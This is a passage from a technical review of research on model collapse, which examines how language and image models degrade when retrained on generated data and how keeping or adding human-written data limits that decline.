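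But the last stage can take a long time. Two random texts in a new dataset are copies of the same old text with probability $1/M$, so the chance that two texts differ shrinks by a factor of $1-1/M$ per generation. With 50,000 texts, that chance falls by 0.02% in ten generations and takes about 35,000 generations to halve. Chance alone can remove many rare subjects within ten generations while most of the dataset stays almost as varied as before. If a large dataset becomes visibly repetitive that quickly, something else must be contributing, such as a low sampling temperature or a badly fitted model.

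### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The second worked example has a continuous distribution. Start with a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $n$ numbers from it, estimate their mean and variance, draw $n$ numbers from the Gaussian with those values, and continue. With the usual unbiased estimate, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor,

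$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\sigma_t^2F_t,\qquad F_t=\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1},$$

where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The factor has an average of 1 and a variance of $2/(n-1)$. The expected variance of the curve therefore stays at $\sigma^2$ forever.

Yet the variance shrinks in a typical run. A simpler factor that is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability also has an average of 1. After two steps, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Their average is still 1, but three of the four are below it. For the Gaussian, the logarithm shows how fast this happens. Since $\log F\approx(F-1)-\tfrac12(F-1)^2$, its average is about

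$$-\frac12\times\frac{2}{n-1}=-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

The logarithms add up over $t$ generations, so the typical variance is

$$\sigma_t^2\approx\sigma^2e^{-t/(n-1)}.$$

With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically falls to 36% of its original value after 100 generations and to 0.6% after 500. The average stays higher because a few runs happen to have very large variances.

The mean also drifts, because the average of $n$ draws differs from the current mean by a random amount with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, and the next generation starts from that average. Nothing pulls the mean back towards $\mu$. Over all possible runs, its expected squared distance from $\mu$ after $t$ generations is $t\sigma^2/n$, which grows without limit. In a typical run, however, the steps get smaller as the curve narrows, and the mean eventually settles. For large $n$, its median final distance from $\mu$ is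 about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

The main theorem in the *Nature* version covers both effects for data with any number of dimensions. The variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution goes to infinity. A developer could keep the expected distance finite by taking more samples each time, but the sample sizes would have to grow faster than linearly, because the squared errors add up like $1/n_0+1/n_1+1/n_2+\dots$, which is otherwise infinite.

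### The experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on language with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its average perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. Then they cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. The next model trained on this dataset and wrote another one, again using blocks from the original articles as prompts. They ran nine generations and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

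The models generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable versions of the text so far at each step and returns the most probable one at the end.

In one setting, the researchers kept none of the original data and trained each model for five epochs (passes over the dataset). Perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. In the other, they added a random 10% of the original data in every generation and trained for ten epochs, and performance degraded only slightly.

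The original model assigned high probability to more and more of the generated text, but it also assigned extremely low probability to some of it, so the models were drifting as well as narrowing. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled claims about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether repetition caused the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases. The models then produced less suitable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

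This is good evidence that a small model gets worse when it repeatedly learns from its predecessors' output instead of human text, but weaker evidence for the mechanism in the two worked examples. Those examples assume random draws, whereas the experiment used beam search, which favors the most probable text and so leaves out most of the tail in the first generation. The experiment can't show how much of the damage random sampling would have done.

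The size of the benefit from keeping 10% of the data is also uncertain, because the two settings differ in the number of epochs too. Average perplexity doesn't show which rare subjects, if any, disappeared.

Two features of the design probably reduced the damage. Every prompt was human text, which kept reintroducing the original subjects. The researchers also chose the model that did best on human validation text as the base for later generations. The 2023 version acknowledges that these fine-tuned models showed only early signs of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues did not pretrain a succession of models from scratch, because of the energy required, so the experiment doesn't directly test what happens when generated pages fill the web.

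### Losing words and sentence structures

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) measured how varied the models' text was. It used an OPT model with 350 million parameters and three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts, and writing stories. For each task, the first model trained on human text, and each of the next five trained only on its predecessor's output.

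The table gives three scores, all percentages, for human text and for text from the first and sixth models. Distinct-3 measures variety of wording. The other two scores are mean pairwise distances, one between sentence structures and the other between embeddings of the sentences' meaning.

| Task | Distinct-3 | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
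| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Much of the loss of diversity happened before any model had trained on generated text. For stories, over four fifths of the fall in distinct-3 came between the human-written text and the first model's output, which is ordinary narrowing in a single round. The later declines are the evidence for erosion, and they are clear for wording in all three tasks and for sentence structure in two.

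Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity falls fastest in the most creative task. Their figures support this for sentence structure, but from the first model to the sixth, distinct-3 fell by only 13% for stories, compared with 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts. Sampling settings also differed between tasks. For summaries, top-p was 0.1 and the temperature 0.3, which is close to always taking the most probable token, while for stories they were 0.9 and 0.7. The lower settings may explain why wording narrowed so fast in the less creative tasks.

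The range of meanings barely narrowed by this rather insensitive measure, but Guo and colleagues report that the sentences became less coherent. The abstracts also show how a common feature can take over. Abstracts often include a link to the paper's code or data, and after a few generations the model was adding one invented link after another.

Another experiment added fresh human stories. Each generation's training set combined a tenth of the original training data, unseen by any earlier model, with generated stories based on another 40%, so about a fifth of the set was human-written. This slowed the decline only slightly.

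### Collapse caused by shared random numbers

Some experiments show much faster repetition than sampling theory predicts. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one case to vLLM, the software that generated the text. vLLM can start its random-number generator from a fixed value, or seed, so that results are reproducible. If a user sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same sequence of random numbers. The first words of all the texts are then chosen with the same number, the second words with the next, and so on, which makes unrelated texts share phrases.

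Reusing that seed in the next generation creates a feedback loop. Training makes the tokens selected in the first draw more probable, so the same random numbers then select them by a larger margin. Liu and Han tested the two properties of the seed separately on two StableLM models over three generations. The scores are the final shares of distinct four-word sequences, which started at 0.98 or higher.

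| Random seed | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the batch, same every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by the batch, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One per text, same every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One per text, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss required both seed sharing and reuse. It appeared in seven of the eight models tested. In four runs examined closely, a single phrase ended up in 99% to 100% of the texts. Data released from a peer-reviewed study of model collapse that used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 also showed signs of the shared seed.

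The fault can't explain the results for OPT-125m, because they came from beam search, which uses no random numbers. Fixing the fault doesn't make the training loop safe either. With a separate seed for each text, five of the eight models drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, although their diversity scores stayed high.

### Synthetic biographies and gender bias

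Shumailov and colleagues argue that losing rare cases is also unfair, because such cases often concern marginalised groups. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) looked for this unfairness by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies and then on five generations of synthetic ones. The human-written biographies came in equal numbers from each of 28 professions.

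The researchers compared two ways of generating biographies. In few-shot generation, the prompt contained three human-written biographies from the same profession and a request for a new one. In the second method, the model continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens, so nearly half of the resulting text was human-written. Before the repeated training began, the continuations were closer to the human biographies, while the few-shot biographies had varied wording but differed more in meaning.

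To measure bias, the researchers had each model read human biographies it had not trained on and choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For profession $c$, let $m_c$ and $f_c$ be the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies. The overall gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}(m_c-f_c)^2}.$$

After the first round of training on human text, the gap was 13.2 percentage points, and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For each new dataset, Proskurina and colleagues then either continued training the same model or went back to the starting model. As a control, they trained one model on the human biographies for four more rounds.

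| Further training | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continuations, restarted model | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, restarted model | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Continuations, same model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot, same model | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The gap grew in all four synthetic settings but not in the control, which is good evidence that the generated biographies were responsible. In the setting with continuations and the same model throughout, the accuracy gap in favour of female nurses grew from 9 to 43 points, even though the first 30 tokens of each biography were human-written.

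With few-shot generation, when the same model continued training, the gap peaked in the second generation and then fell almost to where it had started. By then, the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing among four answers, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the gap probably shrank more because the model got worse than because it became fairer.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities decline, and suggest using it as an early warning. The control complicates this conclusion, because training on human biographies also lowered the MMLU score. After four further rounds with the same model, the score was 34.6% with human text and 33.8% with continuations, so most of the loss came from repeated training on a narrow kind of text. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 with continuations, but the researchers measured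 it on each generation's own training data, which was becoming more predictable, so the lower figure is not evidence that the model improved.

Results for individual professions fluctuated. In one run, the gap for physicians went from 5 to 44 to 12 points over three successive generations. The overall pattern is more reliable than any of these figures, but it comes from one small model and one dataset.

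### Image generators that feed on themselves

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2024) compared three training loops for image generators, as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In a fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated images. A synthetic augmentation loop adds the same fixed set of real images in each generation, and a fresh data loop adds new real images each time.

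They also varied the sampling settings that trade variety for realism, which matters because people who post generated pictures online tend to choose the good ones.

Without enough fresh real data in every generation, either quality or diversity progressively fell, and the effect was already appreciable after a few generations. Alemohammad et al. named it Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease. ("Autophagy" means self-eating.) *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) restates the definition formally. If $p_r$ is the real distribution and $\mathcal{G}^t$ is that of the $t$-th model, the process is MAD when

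$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(\mathcal{G}^t,p_r)\big]$$

increases with $t$. This covers drift as well as narrowing, so a generator whose pictures became more varied but less realistic would count.

The image experiments strengthen the case for erosion in one respect, because they include real data, whereas the two worked examples assume that none is left. Preventing erosion in these experiments requires enough new real data, which is a more demanding condition than keeping an archive.

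### What cut tails do to scaling laws

Developers expect a model's error to fall predictably as they add training data, a relationship called a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how this relationship changes when the data comes from a generator with a shortened tail. They assumed that items of knowledge follow a power law, as word frequencies do, so that the $i$-th most common item has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. Their simplest student model only memorises, so it answers correctly about items in its training data and fails on all others.

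Suppose that the generator never produces anything rarer than item $k$. After training on $T$ generated examples, the student's error on real data is roughly

$$T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}+k^{-(\beta-1)},$$

leaving out constant factors. The first term falls as the dataset grows. The second is the total probability of the missing items, and no amount of generated data can reduce it. For $\beta=1.5$ and $k=10{,}000$, the second term is 0.01. The first reaches the same value at a million examples, so beyond that point more data hardly helps.

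The cut can come from top-p sampling or from the generator's own limited training. A generator that trained on $T_0$ examples has only seen items up to a rank of about $T_0^{1/\beta}$. If every generation draws $T_0$ examples from the previous one, the error after $n$ generations is roughly

$$T^{-c}+nT_0^{-c},\qquad c=1-\frac1\beta.$$

The second term grows in proportion to the number of generations. This is discouraging if all the datasets are the same size, but much less so for a single round with a strong generator and a small student. With $\beta=1.5$ and $T_0$ a thousand times larger than $T$, the second term takes ten generations to equal the first.

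Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. They gave it the first 96 tokens of each passage, had it generate the last 32, and trained the next model only on those 32. The first generated dataset was useful up to a point, but the second was much less useful. Replacing a random 2% of the generated data with original text made the damage much smaller.

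In their theory, even a tiny share $\pi$ of real data eventually lets the memorising student improve again. Its error stays on a plateau until the dataset reaches about $k^\beta/\pi$ examples, then resumes falling. With the numbers above and 2% real data, that point comes at about 50 million examples. The student recovers fully only if every question has one right answer. Ordinary text has many possible continuations, so a student trained on a fixed mixture learns the proportions in that mixture and never quite matches those in human text.

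Assuming that the student only memorises makes the calculation possible but exaggerates the harm. A real language model can often handle an item it has never seen because the item resembles others it has seen. However, it cannot work out an isolated fact, such as the date of an obscure battle, by generalising.

### Collapse from a small synthetic share

Later in 2024, a group with some of the same members made the most pessimistic claim in this literature. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They proved this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs. When the number of examples $n$ is much larger than $d$, the error on real data is approximately

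$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n}+p^2c^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ measures how much the synthetic answers differ from the real ones. The first term vanishes as the dataset grows, but the second remains. Giving the synthetic examples less weight in training helps only if their weight goes to zero.

The second term may be very small. With $\sigma^2=c^2=1$ and a synthetic share of 1%, it is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall to that level until there are 10,000 examples per input. With a share of 10%, the second term is 0.01, and the first term reaches that level at 100 examples per input. "Collapse" here means that the error stops falling at some level, which may be too low to notice.

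The result also depends on $c^2$ staying above zero however much data there is. A generator that improves as the dataset grows would keep lowering the floor. Dohmatob and colleagues count any training data that differs from the test distribution as synthetic, so human-written legal documents could cause the same collapse in a model tested on novels. The theorem describes the harm from training on a mismatched source, and it applies to a single round of training as well as to a succession of models.

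Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction on language with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and a collection of children's stories. Adding stories from another GPT-2 model made the loss fall more slowly as training data increased. The loss did not stop falling, though they expect that it eventually would. The "real" stories were also generated by a language model, Mixtral. In the much larger pretraining runs by Kang and colleagues, mixtures with rephrased web text showed no such slowdown.

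In another experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes only on generated stories. The larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens, but the smaller ones had lower loss beyond about 30 billion, so making models bigger does not reliably solve the problem.

The pessimistic view is still current. In August 2026, Xie and Hu repeated that even a small synthetic share can cause model collapse and called it inevitable when no real data is left. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) takes the middle position that small fixed shares of human data are insufficient but enough human data can prevent collapse. It describes the amount needed as an open problem.

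## The view that collapse is avoidable if human data is kept

In most experiments where models degrade on generated data, only the first model trains on human data. Developers don't usually discard human data this way. Web pages from 2020 are still online when they train the next model, and the large AI companies have their own copies.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of retraining. Under "replace", each model trains only on the previous model's output. Under "accumulate", each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model. If all the batches are the same size, the original data makes up half of the second model's training set, a third of the third model's, and so on. Its share approaches zero, but all of it stays in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the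 error on real data stays below a fixed limit, however many generations follow.

### Why the error stays bounded

They proved this for linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. The true answers are $y=x\cdot w^*$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, where $x$ contains $d$ inputs. The first model fits $T$ real examples and estimates $w^*$ as $\hat w_1$. It then generates new answers for the same $T$ values of $x$, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on those.

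Let $e_n$ be the error that the noise in batch $n$ adds to a fit on that batch alone. Under replace, the error of model $n$ is the error of model $n-1$ plus $e_n$, so $\hat w_n=w^*+e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n$. The expected squared error is $E_1=\sigma^2d/(T-d-1)$ for the first model and $nE_1$ for model $n$.

Under accumulate, all the batches contain the same questions, so the fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The old batches average out to $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the new batch alone would give $\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$. Therefore

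$$\hat w_n=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1}+\frac1n\big(\hat w_{n-1}+e_n\big)=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}.$$

Each new error counts for only $1/n$ of its size, or $1/n^2$ when squared, and the total is

$$E_1\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\Big)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\approx1.64\,E_1.$$

Accumulating also means training on more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third arrangement, in which the developer discards the old data but generates $n$ times as much new data in generation $n$. The error then grows logarithmically with $n$. The table gives the error as a multiple of $E_1$.

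| Generations | Replace | Replace, growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

When $T$ is much larger than $d$, the error is roughly proportional to $1/T$. Retraining forever on accumulated data then raises the error about as much as discarding 39% of the original examples and training once.

In the proof, every generation of the model answers the same real questions, so the range of questions can't narrow. A language model that generates a dataset usually writes the questions too, and the proof doesn't cover whether rare questions would keep appearing in that case.

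### The experiments with language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on the stories from *TinyStories*. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and they trained a new model either on that collection alone or on the original stories and all the collections generated so far. The table shows the loss on held-out original stories.

| Model and setting | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Fourth, replace, growing datasets |
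|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – |
| Same, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Same fifth, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacing the data raised the loss in every setting, but accumulating it never did. By the tenth generation of replacement, the small GPT-2 model's perplexity had risen from about 6 to 18, and it had reached about 19,000 when the temperature was 0.3.

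The loss fell under accumulate partly because the fourth model trained for longer, making one pass through a pool four times as large. The rows for a fifth of the stories help to separate the effect of this extra training from that of the generated stories. Three passes through the original stories lowered the loss to 1.99, while one pass through a pool of original and generated stories, four times as large, lowered it only to 2.28. By this measure the generated stories did no harm, but extra passes through the originals would have helped more.

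A model's output can also narrow severely while its average loss stays low. Suppose that a quarter of the pool is original stories and the rest is one story repeated. A student that learned this mixture perfectly would produce the repeated story three quarters of the time. It would still give each original story at least a quarter of its true probability, so its loss on the original stories would rise by at most $\log 4$, or 1.39, per story, which is 0.007 per token for a story of 200 tokens.

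An experiment with pictures of faces had a similar result. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated data, the error of their image models rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender. But the models no longer seemed to generate faces with glasses or accessories. They could still reproduce glasses accurately when reconstructing a real photograph, so they were still able to produce them but rarely did. The stories can't be used to test how well human variety survives, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" ones.

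### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 publications on the subject and found eight definitions, often left unstated, with some papers using several. They also forecast which kinds of collapse are likely when companies pretrain large models on web data.

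| What counts as model collapse | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A rapid, critical rise in average error on real data | Won't happen |
| Any rise in that error compared with training on real data alone | None given |
| Error that grows without limit over the generations | Won't happen |
| Variance that shrinks towards zero | None given |
| A change in the scaling law, so that more data helps less than expected | May happen |
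| Modes of the real data that disappear or merge | Will happen, extent unclear |
| Loss of the real data's tail | Will happen, extent unclear |
| Invented output unlike anything in the real data | None given |

The regression result counts as collapse under the second definition, because accumulating data raises the error by up to 64%, but not under the third, because the error never rises beyond that limit. The same ambiguity explains a dispute over one of the image experiments by Alemohammad et al., in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad et al. called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser et al. concluded from the same chart that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

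Even a single proof can mix definitions of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that Shumailov and colleagues' refitted bell curve moves ever farther from the original because its mean wanders, not because its variance shrinks or its tails vanish.

They also reexamine the language experiment with OPT-125m. In a chart from the 2023 version, perplexity on real articles rises, falls again and levels off at what they read as 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They conclude that the error wasn't growing without limit and that the experiment didn't show that any modes or tails had been lost. Only the last definition of collapse fits, because later models generated text that the first model would never have produced.

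They are right that this isn't runaway error, although nine generations can't show that the plateau is permanent. Their conclusion about the tail is less convincing, because the amount of text that the original model considered likely grows, as one would expect if the tail were shrinking.

### Which conditions are realistic

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues list five trends that they think an experiment should follow to predict the future of large models. Computing power for pretraining and dataset size both grow, with datasets rising from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Data quality improves, synthetic text accumulates alongside real text, and the share of real text falls. The replace experiments don't meet these criteria, because existing web text remains available after a model is trained. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Is Model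 Collapse Inevitable?*, so it isn't surprising that accumulate does well by their criteria, but the criteria are reasonable for pretraining. Kang and colleagues found that mixing web text with rewrites did no general harm, which also fits the criteria, though they tested only a single round.

The criteria don't fit every developer. A team that trains each small model only on its predecessor's output is replacing its data. A company with a fixed computing budget may train on only a sample of the available data. The loss seemed to stabilise in experiments with this arrangement, but when Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that it always would.

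They also object that warnings of collapse seldom include a timescale. They calculate that if each dataset is a random sample from the one before, the number of generations until all texts are identical is proportional to the number of texts times the entropy of the original distribution. This overstates the time when there are many kinds of text, because the average number of generations is at most about twice the number of texts. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, total collapse is too far off to matter.

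But in the same process, many rare subjects disappear within a few generations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues accept that losing these tails of the data is a real threat, often at the expense of minority groups, and they call for more research on it. To their knowledge, nobody has worked out how accumulating data affects any kind of collapse except a rise in average error. The best evidence for accumulating data therefore doesn't cover the loss of tails they expect.

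### How much of the web is machine-written

The share of human-written text in future training data depends partly on how much of the web is written by language models. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They used the detection model Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted pages that scored 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI authorship.

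In July 2026, 10% of the pages did. The average for the first samples of 2026 was 9.4% on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org and about 1% on .edu and .gov. These figures include many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, so the 35% comes from at most about 1,500 pages, which aren't a random sample of the web. But a separate analysis of pages from the Internet Archive also produced 35%. False positives have little effect on the figure, since the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The low threshold has a larger effect, because it includes pages that people wrote and a model edited. The share among the newest pages is probably higher than 35%, because the figure covers everything published since late 2022 and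 AI authorship has been rising.

### How much fresh human data is needed

If about a third of new pages are partly machine-written, most still add new human text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied this case in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, assuming that nobody can tell the two kinds of text apart. Their real data follows a Gaussian distribution, and the first model estimates its mean and variance from $n_r$ real examples. Each generation $t$ adds $n_b(t)$ new examples. An expected share $\alpha_t$ of these comes from the current model and the rest from the real distribution. The next model refits the mean and variance to all $N_{t+1}$ examples collected so far.

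Let $f_t$ be the share of the pool that consists of fresh real data from the latest batch. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when these shares add up to infinity:

$$f_1+f_2+f_3+\dots=\infty,\qquad\text{where } f_t=\frac{(1-\alpha_t)\,n_b(t)}{N_{t+1}}.$$

To see why the sum matters, suppose that the current mean is off by $\delta$. The synthetic part of the new batch is off by $\delta$ on average and the real part by nothing, so the batch as a whole is off by $\alpha_t\delta$. Adding it to the pool leaves an average error of

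$$\delta\,(1-f_t).$$

Each generation removes a small fraction of the old error that remains, and that error shrinks to zero only if the fractions add up to infinity. The new batches also add sampling noise, but its effect fades as the pool grows.

With batches of equal size, $n_b(t)/N_{t+1}$ is roughly $1/t$, and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ is infinite. Any fixed share of real data is therefore enough, even 1% of each batch. The share can also fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly, like $1/\ln t$. If it falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the sum is finite and some of the error remains forever.

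Convergence can be extremely slow, though. The expected squared error of the mean falls in proportion to

$$N^{-1}\ \text{ if }\alpha<\tfrac12,\qquad N^{-2(1-\alpha)}\ \text{ if }\alpha>\tfrac12,$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, twice as much data halves the squared error, just as with purely real data. When 75% is synthetic, halving it takes 4 times as much data, at 90% it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about $10^{15}$ times. Early on, the error can even grow. With 20 real examples at the start and batches of 10, it rises by 25% at a synthetic share of 90% before it begins to fall.

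Recognising real text would therefore be very valuable. A pool of a million examples that is 90% synthetic contains about 100,000 real ones, but the pooled estimate is only about as accurate as one from 100 real examples.

The 35% figure for recent web pages is below the safe limit of one half, but it is a share of pages rather than words, and it is growing.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with various fixed shares of real data. When every batch included some real pictures, the retrained generators were always better than the first one. Without real pictures, the generator never improved, but any deterioration was limited. The theory was too optimistic about generators trained on a high share of synthetic data, which eventually stopped improving.

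### Applying the result to 175 seeds

A fixed seed set adds no fresh data, so the synthetic share $\alpha_t$ is always 1, every term of the sum is zero, and the estimates never reach the true values. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean's expected squared error here stays between $1/n_r$ and $2/n_r$ times the true variance. With 175 seeds, the mean is typically off by 8% to 11% of a standard deviation, however much data the models generate.

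The expected variance never falls below $1-2/n_r$ of the true value, so the expected loss is at most 2/175, or 1.14%. Half of that is already present in the first fit, because the formula they use slightly underestimates variance in small samples. If each generation instead replaced the data with 175 new draws, a typical run would lose 44% of its variance in 100 generations, even with an unbiased formula. (The 1.14% is an average over many runs, and a single run can be further off. The proven limit for the average size of the error in one dimension is about 23% of the true variance.)

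The Gaussian model's loss of about 1% of variety can't be assumed to hold for *Self-Instruct*. In that model, all the generator's information comes from the 175 seeds, and each new generator is fitted to the whole pool. GPT-3 had already been trained on a huge corpus, and it was not retrained as the pool grew. Its existing tendencies determined which tasks it wrote, and the seeds only steered it. Unlike the Gaussian generator, it could write about subjects that no seed mentioned or neglect subjects that several seeds mentioned.

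The result also depends on fair sampling from the fitted distribution. Keeping the human examples stops chance errors from accumulating, but it can't correct a bias that recurs in every batch. Suppose that developers start with 175 human seeds, sample cautiously, so that new examples have 10% less variance than the model's distribution, and refit the model after every small batch. Each batch slightly lowers the variance of the pool, which falls to $(175/N)^{0.1}$ of its original value by the time the pool has $N$ examples. At the final size of the *Self-Instruct* pool, 52,620 instructions including the seeds, the variance would be 57% of its original value. All 175 seeds would still be in the pool, but they would make up only 0.3% of the data.

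### One outside example per generation

Physicists have gone further and claimed that a single real example can prevent collapse. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Poisson distribution and models of coin flips. *Physical Review Letters* published the work in 2026 with Di Sarra as a fourth author, according to a news article by Foffano from Marsili's institute, also titled *Lost in Retraining*.

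They considered the harsher arrangement, replace. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting such models, makes certain averages of the model match those of its training data. The averages of the next dataset are therefore equally likely to be too high or too low, and they drift at random until they reach a value they can't leave, such as all heads or all tails for a coin. Models with more parameters lose variety faster.

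Then they added $m$ outside examples to every generation. The model's parameters $\theta$ now keep fluctuating without getting stuck, and in the long run the probability of finding them at a given value is proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\theta)},$$

where $q$ is the real distribution. In simulations of a simple magnetic system, this formula held even with $m=1$. The effect of one outside example doesn't disappear as the generated datasets grow, although in ordinary statistics it would.

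But a model can escape collapse and still be very inaccurate. Suppose that a subject has a true share of $q$ in the real data. According to the formula, the model's share of that subject has an average of $q$ and a variance of

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{2m+1}.$$

That is the accuracy of an estimate from $2m+1$ real examples. With one outside example per generation, the model's estimate of the subject's share is about as accurate as one based on three real texts, even if the model trains on billions of generated ones. If the true share is 1%, the model's share will be below 0.01% about 85% of the time, although the subject can always come back.

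King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) states that one outside example prevents collapse in all cases. Jangjoo and colleagues more cautiously write that the effect depends on the model and the outside data. They also tried giving the model a prior, an initial assumption about its parameters. This prevented collapse in the magnetic system, but the model still collapsed to zero in one example with a Poisson distribution. King's College London adds that the researchers saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. They haven't yet tested larger networks, which have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.

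### When models collapse although the data is kept

Gaussians and exponential families are unusually well-behaved. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, looked for more general conditions under which accumulating data prevents collapse. They start with $n$ real examples, add $n$ generated ones in each generation and never add fresh real data, so the real share is about $1/T$ after $T$ generations.

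They proved that, with high probability, the error stays within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt n$, provided $n$ is large enough for the number of generations, $T$. The required $n$ grows only with powers of the logarithm of $T$, so going from a thousand generations to a million raises the required $n$ less than 16-fold. The proof requires that a small change in the parameters never changes the model abruptly and that every change in the parameters has some effect on the output.

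Without such conditions, a model can collapse even though all the real data is still in the pool. In Barzilai and Shamir's first counterexample, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model is almost perfect, but because its largest training example falls slightly short of 1, it also gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. There is about a one-in-five chance that the next batch contains such a value. Barzilai and Shamir designed the family of models so that a very narrow spike can fit a stray value extremely well, which raises the likelihood enough to outweigh all the real data. The second model is chosen to maximise the likelihood, so it places its spike at the stray value and ends up far from the real distribution.

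This first construction has to be tailored to the number of examples. In a second construction, the same family of models collapses for any number of examples $n$, after a number of generations that can grow as slowly as $\log\log n$. Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial and doubt that similar failures could occur without such abrupt behaviour.

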